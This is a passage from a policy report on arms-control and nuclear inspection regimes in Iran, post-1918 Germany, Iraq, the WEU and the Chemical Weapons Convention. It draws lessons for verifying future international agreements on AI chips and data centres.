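This made violations visible but did not force Iran to comply. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments step by step. The agency reported that Iran was using its declared equipment to make parts for centrifuges the agreement did not allow, and was making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that had not been under continuous seals and surveillance.

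### How the record broke

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the agreement altogether. It no longer declared its production of rotors and bellows or let inspectors check its stock of them. But it agreed to leave the cameras running. Inspectors could service them every three months, and the recordings would stay in Iran under the agency's seal. If Iran returned to the agreement, the agency could watch the recordings to fill in the missing period.

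That plan was first disrupted within four months, when an apparent attack in June 2021 hit the centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there. Iran removed all four, and the destroyed camera's footage was still missing the following January, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut. Crisis Group records that in September 2021 Iran let inspectors service their equipment everywhere except Karaj, which it said was still under security and judicial investigation. The agency could not install new cameras there until December, and it was not certain that the workshop had stayed idle in the meantime.

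Iran then moved production. On 22 January 2022 inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj and took down the cameras, and two days later they set up cameras in a new workshop at Isfahan (IAEA, 2022). On 12 April, the day before production was due to start at another new workshop at Natanz, inspectors installed cameras there and then took the seals off the machines (IAEA, 2022). A factory can move its machines this way without a break in the record, as long as the owner gives notice and waits for the inspectors.

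On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed for the 2015 agreement, which Iran described as going beyond its ordinary safeguards obligations. Over three days inspectors took out 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and stored them in Iran under seal.

The agency's assessment worsened as the gap lengthened. On 9 June, Grossi wrote in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that the data lost at Karaj already made it impossible to fully reconstruct rotor and bellows production. Until then, the agency could still have used the remaining recordings to check whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with the evidence. Grossi thought this might still be possible if the cameras were running again within three to four weeks.

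Iran did not put them back. According to the September 2022 issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, restoring continuity of knowledge would require Iran to hand over all its records. The agency would then have to test them for consistency, apply extra safeguards and establish whether the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even if this went well, "considerable challenges would remain" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges to the situation before February 2021. By September 2025 the agency was reporting that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

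The agency had continued to inspect the nuclear material itself, though less thoroughly than before. Its inspectors were inside the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. They knew that Iran's three working enrichment plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed. But they had been unable to verify centrifuge manufacturing for over four years, so they could not tell how many more Iran had made.

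### Access since the attacks of June 2025

The Israeli attacks, which the United States joined, lasted until 24 June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged all three of those plants. They also hit buildings at Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan where Iran made centrifuge parts. The agency stopped inspecting on the first day of the attacks, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

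The attacks also interrupted the agency's record of Iran's uranium. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded plant. Iran has not reported what happened to the material at the bombed sites. The agency had previously verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent and estimated the rest, but it cannot now say how much there is or where it is.

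On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Under the stricter design rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, Iran should have told the IAEA about the plant when it decided to build it.

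Access briefly improved in the autumn. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi told the agency's board that by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not touched (IAEA 2025). His statement contradicts a later Associated Press report that the agency has inspected only Bushehr, a nuclear power plant on the Gulf coast, since June 2025. In a resolution on 20 November, the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

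In February 2026 the agency told Iran that it had seen, in satellite images, regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could find out the reason for the traffic only by visiting, and the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran answered that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks and repeated that normal safeguards were impossible under continuing threats. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all its inspections in the country.

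Inspectors have since returned to Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. Grossi told the board's November meeting that it was the only site they had inspected in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning.

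Iran blames the attacks for the disruption. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The attacks did cause the interruption of June 2025, and a country under threat of bombing has an obvious reason to fear that an inspector's notes could help choose the next targets. But the attacks do not explain the loss of the centrifuge record, which Iran closed to inspectors in 2021.

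### Why a later count may not fill the gap

The agency says it must urgently address the gap in its knowledge of Iran's uranium, but that it will never be able to restore the record of centrifuge parts. It has a fairly good figure for the uranium from June 2025. If Iran presented the material, inspectors could weigh and sample it and compare the result with that figure. They might still have to argue about how much lay under rubble and how much Iran had enriched since, but they would know roughly how much to look for.

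Inspectors have no such figure for rotors. They could count the rotors Iran showed them, but to learn how many it had made and broken since the last good count, they would depend largely on Iran's own records. If those records left out 500 rotors that were stored somewhere else, the inspectors' count would still match the records. More thorough visits to the workshops would not help much, because a workshop that is idle today may have been busy in 2023.

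The same could happen at a chip plant. If a government expelled inspectors for three months from a plant able to finish 100,000 AI chips a month, it might later admit to making 200,000 and hide the other 100,000. Inspectors could at least set an upper limit of 300,000 by multiplying the plant's monthly capacity by the length of the gap. This should work better for chips than it would have for rotors, as long as chip production needs large plants whose capacity outsiders can estimate. Iran was able to open new rotor workshops in January and April 2022. But inspectors would still not know where the missing chips were, and after a long gap the limit would be too high to be of much use.

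Iran's case also suggests that it matters where inspectors' records are kept. The agency left more than a year of recordings under seal in Iran and has not been able to use them. An agreement on chips could require cameras and counters to send their data abroad as they collect it, so that a government that expelled inspectors could not withhold the data already recorded. Iran's complaint about confidentiality suggests that this would be hard to negotiate, because the data would continuously show activity at the plant and could help anyone who wanted to attack it.

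## Inspections imposed on a defeated state: Germany and Iraq

Iran could shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops because it had admitted them by agreement. Germany after the First World War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War did not have that choice, because the victors made inspection a condition of peace and threatened force if the loser resisted. Both governments hid weapons anyway, so the two cases are evidence of how much inspectors can learn from an unwilling host.

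### The Allied inspectors in Germany

Under Article 168 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, Germany could make arms only in factories that the Allies had approved. It had to close all its other arms factories within three months of the treaty taking effect. Articles 203 to 210, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, set up separate commissions to check the army, navy and air force. Their officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they thought desirable. Germany had to tell the commissions where its arms factories and depots were and give them any documents they thought necessary. It also had to pay for the inspections and supply the labour to destroy its own weapons.

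The military commission in Germany had powers that the Americans at Votkinsk lacked, but it had to inspect thousands of factories rather than one. J. H. Morgan, a British general on the commission, counted 7,000 munitions factories in Germany, according to the Patea & Waverley Press' *Disarming Germany* (1925). The commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, which Burns and Urquidi (1968) judge too few for the work in *Disarmament in Perspective*. Even so, inspectors made 33,381 visits in 39½ months of activity, or about 28 a day, according to Tanner (1992) in *From Versailles to Baghdad*. By 1924 they had inspected nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to operate. Allied engineers found about twice as many arms facilities as the German authorities had reported.

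The commission stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, where Krupp, Germany's leading arms maker, had its main works. Germany objected that the right to make frequent visits did not include a right to stay. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allied committee overseeing the inspections, overruled the objection.

The inspectors also started late. The treaty took effect in January 1920, 14 months after the armistice, and by then the German army had disbanded most of its units and sold, destroyed or lost track of many weapons. The Allies therefore never had a reliable starting count of German weapons, and they argued with Germany for years about how much it had destroyed before the inspectors arrived.

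### Bath taps from fuse machines

Many machines could make both military and civilian goods. General Francis Bingham, who ran the commission's armaments branch, found that the machinery for sporting rifles was practically the same as the machinery for military ones. Factory owners hurried to put their equipment to civilian use so they could keep it. At Spandau, near Berlin, machines built to make fuses now made bath taps, and others that had punched holes in cartridge cases punched them in trouser buttons.

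Morgan said nearly all the converted machines had done war work, but that the Allies could not scrap them all without destroying German industry. A member of the British parliament asked whether converting such plant broke the treaty, which called for its destruction. The war secretary said it did not, because the commission was supervising the conversion (Hansard (1921)). By 1926 the commission had authorised only 33 factories to make war material, and even these were mainly doing commercial work (Hansard (1926)).

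However, conversion could be reversed. Morgan thought most of the plant could return to war work at very short notice, and Bingham admitted that he could not rule this out in wartime. Inspectors therefore have to keep checking a converted machine for as long as it exists, unlike one that has been destroyed. They would also have to keep checking a data centre whose operator promised to switch it from training to inference.

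### What the inspectors removed and what survived

German officials often obstructed the inspections. Liaison officers failed to appear, which gave managers an excuse to refuse entry. The commission's report of February 1925, as summarised in the Shannon News' *Automatic Explosion Threat* (1925), describes inspectors waiting eight hours outside a building at Potsdam while they could see war material through the windows. Inspectors sealed the doors of a factory in Wittenau, but someone removed the material through the windows. German courts gave heavy sentences to people they suspected of revealing secret depots.

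The commission instead paid informers 2.5 per cent or less of the value of whatever they helped to find, up to a limit of 10,000 marks. Inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels at a single plant in Saxony.

Despite the obstruction, Germany lost most of its weapons. By 1922 it had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and 104,000 machine guns, according to a *New York Times* count that Tanner cites. In February 1927, a month after the commission left, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army illegally held about 350,000 rifles and 12,000 machine guns. That is about one hidden rifle for every 17 destroyed, and one hidden machine gun for every nine. The comparison is rough, since Germany may have made or imported some of the hidden weapons after 1922. Heye also reported that the army had no tanks and only enough ammunition for a day's battle.

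Krupp also lost about 10,000 machines and other installations and over 800,000 gauges, dies and tools, according to company records. Prosecutors quoted these records when they tried Krupp's managers after the Second World War (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for NMT 10*, 1947). But Krupp kept the ability to design weapons. It retained many of its gun designers on other work, and in January 1922 it secretly agreed with the German defence ministry to go on developing guns. It licensed designs to Bofors, a Swedish company, and German officers attended the firing tests in Sweden. A dummy company in the Netherlands designed submarines. The German navy had a new submarine in service within three and a half months of Hitler openly rejecting the treaty's military limits in March 1935.

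Krupp had reasons to exaggerate its defiance, and it made some of these claims in 1940, when it was asking the German armed forces for higher prices. The production figures are less dramatic. According to Burns and Urquidi, Krupp delivered five tanks in August 1933 and 100 the following year. In an internal history, Krupp's gun designers also complained that inspectors and informers had left the firm's hands "completely tied". Inspectors seem to have stopped most arms production inside Germany. They had much less effect on design, which needed only a small office, and they had no right to follow German companies abroad. The German army also tested aircraft, tanks and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where the commission could not go.

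### When threats worked

In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, if Germany did not meet their demands. By the autumn Germany had carried out most of the disarmament terms. France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in January 1923, though their aim was to enforce payment of war reparations. Germany responded with passive resistance, and inspections almost stopped until September 1924. When they resumed, inspectors made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had met about 95 per cent of the terms.

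The threat of 1921 worked when the Allies were united and Germany could avoid punishment by disarming. In 1923 Germany was already being punished for a different offence, so it had little reason to help the inspectors.

Burns and Urquidi compared the inspectors' findings with captured German records and concluded that the inspectors had often missed details but had not missed any important evasion. They warn, however, that treaty-breakers may not put their violations in writing. They also found that after the inspectors left in 1927, military attachés and spies were about as good at detecting violations as the inspectors had been, and that Germany did not speed up its rearmament until 1934.

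The inspectors still mattered, because the attachés were watching a country that had already lost most of its weapons under the inspectors' supervision, and the attachés' evidence was harder to use. In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to endorse it. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that Britain's own information came from secret sources that it could not offer as proof. Britain could have offered an inspector's signed report, though it was also reluctant to confront Germany during disarmament talks.

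### UN inspectors in Iraq

Iraq accepted inspection in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this. The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme, whose discovery led to reforms in nuclear inspection.

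UNSCOM's inspectors could enter any site, keep documents, interview staff, take samples out of Iraq and photograph the country from the air. By the end of 1991 they had carried out 23 missions and covered about 120 sites, according to Johan Molander's chapter in Tanner's volume.

Iraq fought hardest to protect its nuclear programme. In June 1991 inspectors went to a barracks to look for calutrons, which are large magnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi officials kept them out until the trucks carrying the machines had left. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York then directed the team to Fallujah, where the trucks had gone, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots as the inspectors chased the trucks. The Security Council issued a stern warning, and Iraq eventually admitted the programme. A human source had also helped by explaining sample results and satellite photographs that analysts had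 not understood. Molander attributed UNSCOM's success to its sweeping powers, which a united Security Council backed, and to its access to information that did not come from Iraq.

Besides destroying weapons, UNSCOM had to monitor the dual-use factories that Iraq could keep. It did this in several ways:

- Iraq declared its dual-use equipment and activities every six months.
- Inspectors tagged important machines, and also the short-range missiles that Iraq could keep, so that they could recognise each item on later visits.
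- Cameras at missile plants and other sites sent pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. At some chemical plants, automatic samplers collected air for analysis.
- A team based in Baghdad visited sites at irregular intervals, mostly without notice, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).
- UNSCOM obtained records of what Iraq had bought abroad. From 1996, exporting countries also had to report sales of dual-use goods to Iraq.

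The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) explains how UNSCOM decided where to look. It would concentrate on production methods that Iraq had already mastered when inspecting inside the country, and on goods Iraq could not make itself when monitoring imports. This approach used a small staff efficiently, but it required an accurate history of Iraq's weapons programmes, and Iraq was lying about that history.

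### How the purpose of al-Hakam came out

Al-Hakam, a fermentation plant south-west of Baghdad, had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons, but Iraq presented it as an animal feed plant.

Iraq at first denied ever having an offensive biological programme, and early inspections did not prove otherwise. In 1992 Molander reported that UNSCOM had inspected a dozen biological sites and found no link to the military. He gave a plant making foot-and-mouth disease vaccine as an example of a harmless site. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made botulinum toxin at its foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, Daura.

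Inspectors could not tell what al-Hakam was for just by visiting it, because the same fermenters can grow animal feed or anthrax. The plant's raw materials gave better evidence. Growing bacteria in bulk takes large amounts of nutrients called growth media, and late in 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state import agency had bought quantities of these. The Middle East Policy Council calls this find the first breakthrough. UNSCOM then tried to draw up a material balance, much as the IAEA does for uranium, by comparing what Iraq had imported with what it could show it had used. About 17 tonnes were in question by the summer of 1995, according to Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995).

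This review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that al-Hakam made biological weapons agents. Together with inspections and interviews, it firmly convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong, as Britain's official Iraq Inquiry recounts. In February 1995, Saddam Hussein and his advisers discussed the biological file and how UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, might interpret it, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995).

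Iraq badly wanted the Security Council to lift its sanctions, and Ekéus would not report that the biological file was closed. Iraq gave way in stages that summer:

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits making biological agents, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq hands over what it calls a full disclosure, still denying that it had weapons |
| 7 August | Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan |
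| 17 August | Iraq admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | UNSCOM takes possession of a large cache of documents |

Iraq admitted making the agents five weeks before Hussein Kamel defected, mainly because of inspection and import records. His defection probably forced the second admission, since Iraq's leaders now had to assume that he would tell UNSCOM about the weapons. They blamed him for having hidden the information. The documents mattered most for other programmes. When inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence from the documents, it acknowledged a much larger effort to make the nerve agent VX than it had previously declared.

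When Hussein Kamel met Ekéus in Amman on 22 August, he also said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. These statements, recorded in UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), received much less attention.

UNSCOM supervised the demolition of the al-Hakam plant in 1996. By then Iraq had disclosed that it had also assembled bombs there and had intended to fill biological munitions at the site. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq had still not satisfactorily explained how it had filled and destroyed the missile warheads.

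### The search for weapons that no longer existed

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present. This broke the Security Council's rules and made it very hard to establish how many had existed. In 1992 Iraq said it had destroyed 89 missiles, but by 1995 UNSCOM had worked out that the true number was 83. Iraq had added six to hide that it was making its own missile engines. The United Nations said UNSCOM would have to re-examine all of Iraq's claims about what it had destroyed.

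UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. A successor body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), returned in November 2002 as the United States prepared to invade. Under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, it made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons. It found that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than 150 kilometres, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. But it could not confirm what had happened to some older material, including anthrax that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later.

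The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team, searched Iraq after the invasion and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some chemical munitions from before 1991. The team did suspect that Iraq hoped to resume its biological programme. Iraq had worked on making its own growth media in the 1990s, for example, but the team found no direct evidence that Iraq had used them to grow anthrax after 1991.

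### Does inspection fail without cooperation?

Inspectors exposed Iraq's calutrons and al-Hakam without Iraq's cooperation, and Germany lost most of its weapons even though it did not cooperate either. In both countries, inspectors had information the host did not control, from informers, satellites or foreign suppliers, and the backing of governments willing to apply pressure.

Inspectors found it much harder to show that Iraq had nothing left than to catch it with something banned. Finding a calutron was enough to disprove Iraq's denials. But to confirm that Iraq had destroyed a particular batch of anthrax, inspectors needed honest records and witnesses, or remains they could measure. Iraq had destroyed the material in secret and then lied about related matters, so by 2003 even a truthful answer was hard to check. Inspectors seem to need a state's cooperation more to confirm that it has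 stopped breaking the rules than to catch it breaking them.

Under any later agreement on chips, a government that had secretly scrapped 50,000 undeclared chips and then wanted to admit it might be unable to prove that it no longer had them. The agreement could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to witness the destruction of chips and by offering an amnesty to governments that declare hidden chips before scrapping them.

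### Does failing to find weapons prove little?

The early biological inspections in Iraq suggest that inspectors can miss a weapons programme. They went to a dozen sites and found no link to one, although Iraq had run a biological weapons programme and its production plant at al-Hakam was still standing. Inspectors again found no stockpiles in 2002–03, when Iraq in fact had none.

How much a failed search should change someone's mind depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If p is the chance that a stockpile exists, and d is the chance that inspectors would find it if it did, then after they find nothing the chance that it exists is

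p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a stockpile exists, and inspectors then find nothing. Its confidence should fall to 67 per cent if the inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding a real stockpile, and to 29 per cent if they had a 90 per cent chance.

In 1991 inspectors probably had little chance of recognising a biological weapons plant, because they had not yet traced Iraq's imports and the equipment had civilian uses. By 2003 they had years of records and could enter any site without warning. They had also checked places suggested by foreign intelligence agencies and found no stockpiles. They could still have missed a few litres of anthrax, but large stocks of chemical shells or a working production plant would have been much harder to hide. The searches of 2002–03 therefore deserved more weight than those of 1991, although they lasted only three and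 a half months.

Governments may give too little weight to inspections that find nothing. Molander noticed in 1992 that those supplying intelligence to UNSCOM readily accepted its new discoveries but tended to keep their own estimates when it found nothing.

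## Civilian plants, private owners and trade secrets

UN inspectors could demand al-Hakam's records and have the plant demolished because Iraq had lost a war. Most dual-use plants belong to companies in countries at peace, and nearly all are used for what their owners say. Inspectors there have to get their information from owners who want to keep trade secrets from competitors, protect their customers' information, and can use lawyers to contest requests.

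Inspectors at Votkinsk could wait at the gate for a forbidden object, but a dual-use plant makes products that are forbidden only for certain uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into some ballpoint-pen inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. A drum of it leaving a factory breaks no rule, and the vessels that made it may make a dozen other products in the same year. Inspectors therefore have to ask what went into the vessels, what came out and who bought it, which a competitor would also like to know. They may also learn temperatures, catalysts and yields that have no bearing on weapons but took the company years to work out, just as an inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models.

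The evidence can also disappear quickly. Operators clean equipment between batches for ordinary commercial reasons, so a clean vessel is weak evidence about what it held last month.

### Private firms that had to agree

The Western European Union was a defence alliance of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. According to Raflik's *Arms control*, its members created an Agency for the Control of Armaments in 1954, mainly to reassure France about German rearmament. They all accepted its authority to avoid singling out Germany, though Britain kept its own territory exempt.

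West Germany had promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its soil. The agency had to check such promises and that members' stocks of conventional arms stayed within agreed levels. About 20 experts in Paris sent each government a yearly questionnaire, and teams of three then checked the answers at depots, military units and factories.

The treaty called for tests at irregular intervals rather than routine visits. But many of the factories were private, and the agency had no legal power to enter them. In December 1957 the members tried to solve this with a second agreement, Western European Union's *Convention on the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments* (1957). Under it, a tribunal of three judges would hear claims from firms harmed by inspectors' abuse of authority or other wrongful acts. The tribunal could award compensation and order inspectors to return documents.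 In exchange, firms would lose the power to refuse entry. If one resisted, the tribunal's president could order access, and the national authorities would have to enforce the order.

The convention could take effect only when all seven members had ratified it. Britain did so in July 1960, West Germany in July 1961, Belgium in April 1962 and the Netherlands in February 1963. Hansard (1963) records a minister telling the House of Commons that March that France and Italy had not. Luxembourg ratified in November 1963 and Italy in 1966. France, which had wanted the agency most, signed but never ratified, according to the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States*. The convention therefore never took effect, and the agency never gained the right to enter private factories.

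Inspectors still visited plants with the firms' consent, which they sought a few weeks in advance. They called these visits "agreed control measures". No firm had ever refused, according to Western European Union's *Twenty-Fourth Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (1979). The agency carried out 68 checks in 1978, at depots and military units as well as factories. For the chemical checks, it asked the government concerned for information, used the reply to choose plants, and visited them with national officials present. It found no sign of chemical weapons production.

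That result is weak evidence. A few weeks is plenty of time to clean a chemical plant, and the agency planned its programme assuming that members were keeping their promises. A British admiral who reported on the agency for the alliance's assembly warned early on that advance notice conflicted directly with the treaty's requirement for irregular tests (Hansard, 1959). Without a legal right of entry, the inspectors could still get in, but not by surprise. Raflik nevertheless credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. It seems to have done so by giving governments that already wanted to trust each other a regular way to show good faith, which would be less useful between rivals.

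Governments caused more trouble than firms. The agency had no controls on biological or atomic weapons. According to agency papers summarised in *Armaments control*, from the European integration archive CVCE, relations were friendly during a 1958 trial of factory inspections in France only because the inspectors had accepted French limits on what they saw. In 1975 inspectors visited a missile factory at Bourges at less than 24 hours' notice, and the French refused to show them the Pluton, a nuclear-capable missile. The agency official who reviewed the visit wanted longer notice because the factory had not had time to prepare its production figures. Inspectors may need to give notice if they want to check a factory's records, but notice also gives the owner time to hide things.

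### A law behind the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, dealt with private owners by requiring each member government to pass laws that bind its own companies. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. The convention also avoided the problem of 1957, since it needed 65 ratifications to take effect and no single country could hold it up.

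Some parties to the convention have not passed all the laws it requires. Among 24 countries that belong to a UN conference on the Middle East, 14 have full legislation, five have partial legislation and five have none, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Of the five with none, three have joined the convention and two have not.

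Inspectors dealt with weapons plants and civilian plants separately. Fourteen states declared 97 plants that had made chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work, and inspectors confirmed the results. The convention allows conversion only if the plant is no easier to turn back to weapons than an ordinary chemical plant. General Bingham's inspectors in Germany had no comparable standard for fuse machines. Under the convention's standard, a converted plant can still be as easy to turn to weapons as an ordinary one, so the rest of the industry needs watching too.

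The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much civilian industry needs them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic (carbon-based) chemicals that are not on any list, because some of these plants could switch to weapons agents. A site has to declare itself if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that occur in many chemical weapons. The British figures, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), show where inspectors now spend their time:

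| Category | Example | British organisations declaring in 2025 | Inspections in Britain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, used in plastics | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary organic chemicals | Solvents, dyes | 66 | 3 |

Inspectors first visited a British site in the last category in 2003. They have since made 93 such inspections, more than in any other category.

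### One inspection, from notice to report

The inspection process for ordinary organic chemical plants begins when a company reports its past year's production to the national authority, which must pass the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) within 90 days of the end of that year. Britain sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. The OPCW then selects sites to inspect from the declarations it has received, partly at random.

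The OPCW must tell the government at least 120 hours before its team reaches the site (48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant). When the inspectors arrive, managers brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the products and the safety rules. The inspectors then have 24 hours, unless the host agrees to more, to check that the plant's activities match its declaration and, above all, that it is not making any Schedule 1 chemical.

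Inspectors walk through the production areas with escorts and check whether the equipment fits the stated products. A solvent plant would find it hard to explain features such as reactors made of unusually corrosion-resistant metal, air filters far better than the product requires, or a stock of nerve-agent antidotes. Inspectors can also see records where both sides agree that this would help, and may ask for samples. In 2025 they took and analysed samples at one of the three British industrial sites.

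Before leaving, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the host, normally within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. It completes a factual report within ten days, and the government can add comments. The report reaches the OPCW's director-general within 30 days of the inspection. None of the British inspections in 2025 ended with an unresolved issue.

Five days is enough to flush a reactor, though probably not enough to replace it or rebuild the ventilation. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of noticing a plant equipped for weapons than of proving what an ordinary-looking plant made last month. They also come rarely. With three inspections among 66 British organisations, and treating each organisation as one site with an equal chance of selection, the yearly chance of a visit is about 4.5 per cent. The chance of at least one visit in ten years is

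1 − (1 − 3/66)^10 ≈ 37 per cent.

At the 2024 rate of six inspections among 69 organisations, it would be about 60 per cent. That may deter a company from risking its business on a secret contract. A government planning a weapons programme might accept those odds, or leave the plant off its declaration, as Syria's former government did with parts of its programme.

From 1997 to August 2025 the OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year. Its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and its verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million (OPCW, 2025). India (2025) objected to the figure of 210, saying that 241 had been normal before the Covid-19 pandemic.

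Governments have argued about who receives the inspections as well as how many there are. In the late 1990s inspectors were returning to some German plants before they had first visited comparable American ones, because the United States was late in declaring its industry. According to Kelle's *Preventing Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, Germany and other Western countries insisted on a quota for 1999. It allowed at most 38 inspections of Schedule 2 plants in countries that had already declared them, and reserved 50 for countries that declared late. Companies would apparently accept inspection as long as their foreign competitors were inspected too.

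Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention. Member countries may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so a company whose government stayed out would lose customers. An agreement on AI chips could create the same incentive by letting members buy chips only from inspected plants.

### What managed access gives up

Managed access consists of several ordinary techniques for protecting an owner's secrets, and each one leaves the inspector less sure of their conclusion.

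In shrouding, staff cover control panels and proprietary equipment, lock away papers and log off computers. Inspectors cannot tell what is under a cover, so the host is supposed to show in another way that it hides nothing forbidden, perhaps by lifting part of it or letting one inspector look in from the doorway. Shrouding does little to weaken an inspection if the forbidden object, such as a missile, is too big to fit underneath. At a chemical plant it may weaken the inspection a lot, because the covered pipes and instruments could be what distinguishes a pesticide line from a nerve-agent line.

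Under an agreed route, the owner and the inspectors settle in advance which parts of the site the team will see. If the owner alone draws the route, it will avoid anything forbidden. A better version limits the number of buildings but lets the inspectors choose them on the day. If they may enter five of 20 buildings and only one contains a violation, choosing at random gives them a 25 per cent chance of entering that building. They can improve their chances by looking for indirect signs, such as unusual guards or protective clothing, before they choose.

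West Germany held a trial challenge inspection at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) concludes that random checks and indirect signs could dispel a suspicion of chemical weapons "with a fairly high degree of certainty", without revealing sensitive information. But this was a national exercise, and a suspicious foreign government might have been harder to satisfy.

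OPCW inspectors can analyse a sample with a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates a mixture and identifies its components from the masses of their fragments. The full results could reveal much of a company's recipe. In a "blinded" setting, the software compares the results with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and reports only the matches, so the inspector learns nothing about the rest of the mixture.

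The method can identify only the chemicals in its library. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, were not on the convention's schedules until 2020. Until then, an instrument that reported only scheduled chemicals would have missed them. An unexpected match is also a problem, because the inspector may need to see the hidden data to check whether it is a false alarm.

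The plant's own staff usually take the sample while inspectors watch, and the host can keep a duplicate. Inspectors analyse the sample on site where possible, so the company's material stays under its control. If a sample goes abroad, at least two approved laboratories analyse it. These rules protect both sides against tampering, but they limit inspectors to equipment they can carry and give an unwilling host many points to dispute during a 24-hour visit.

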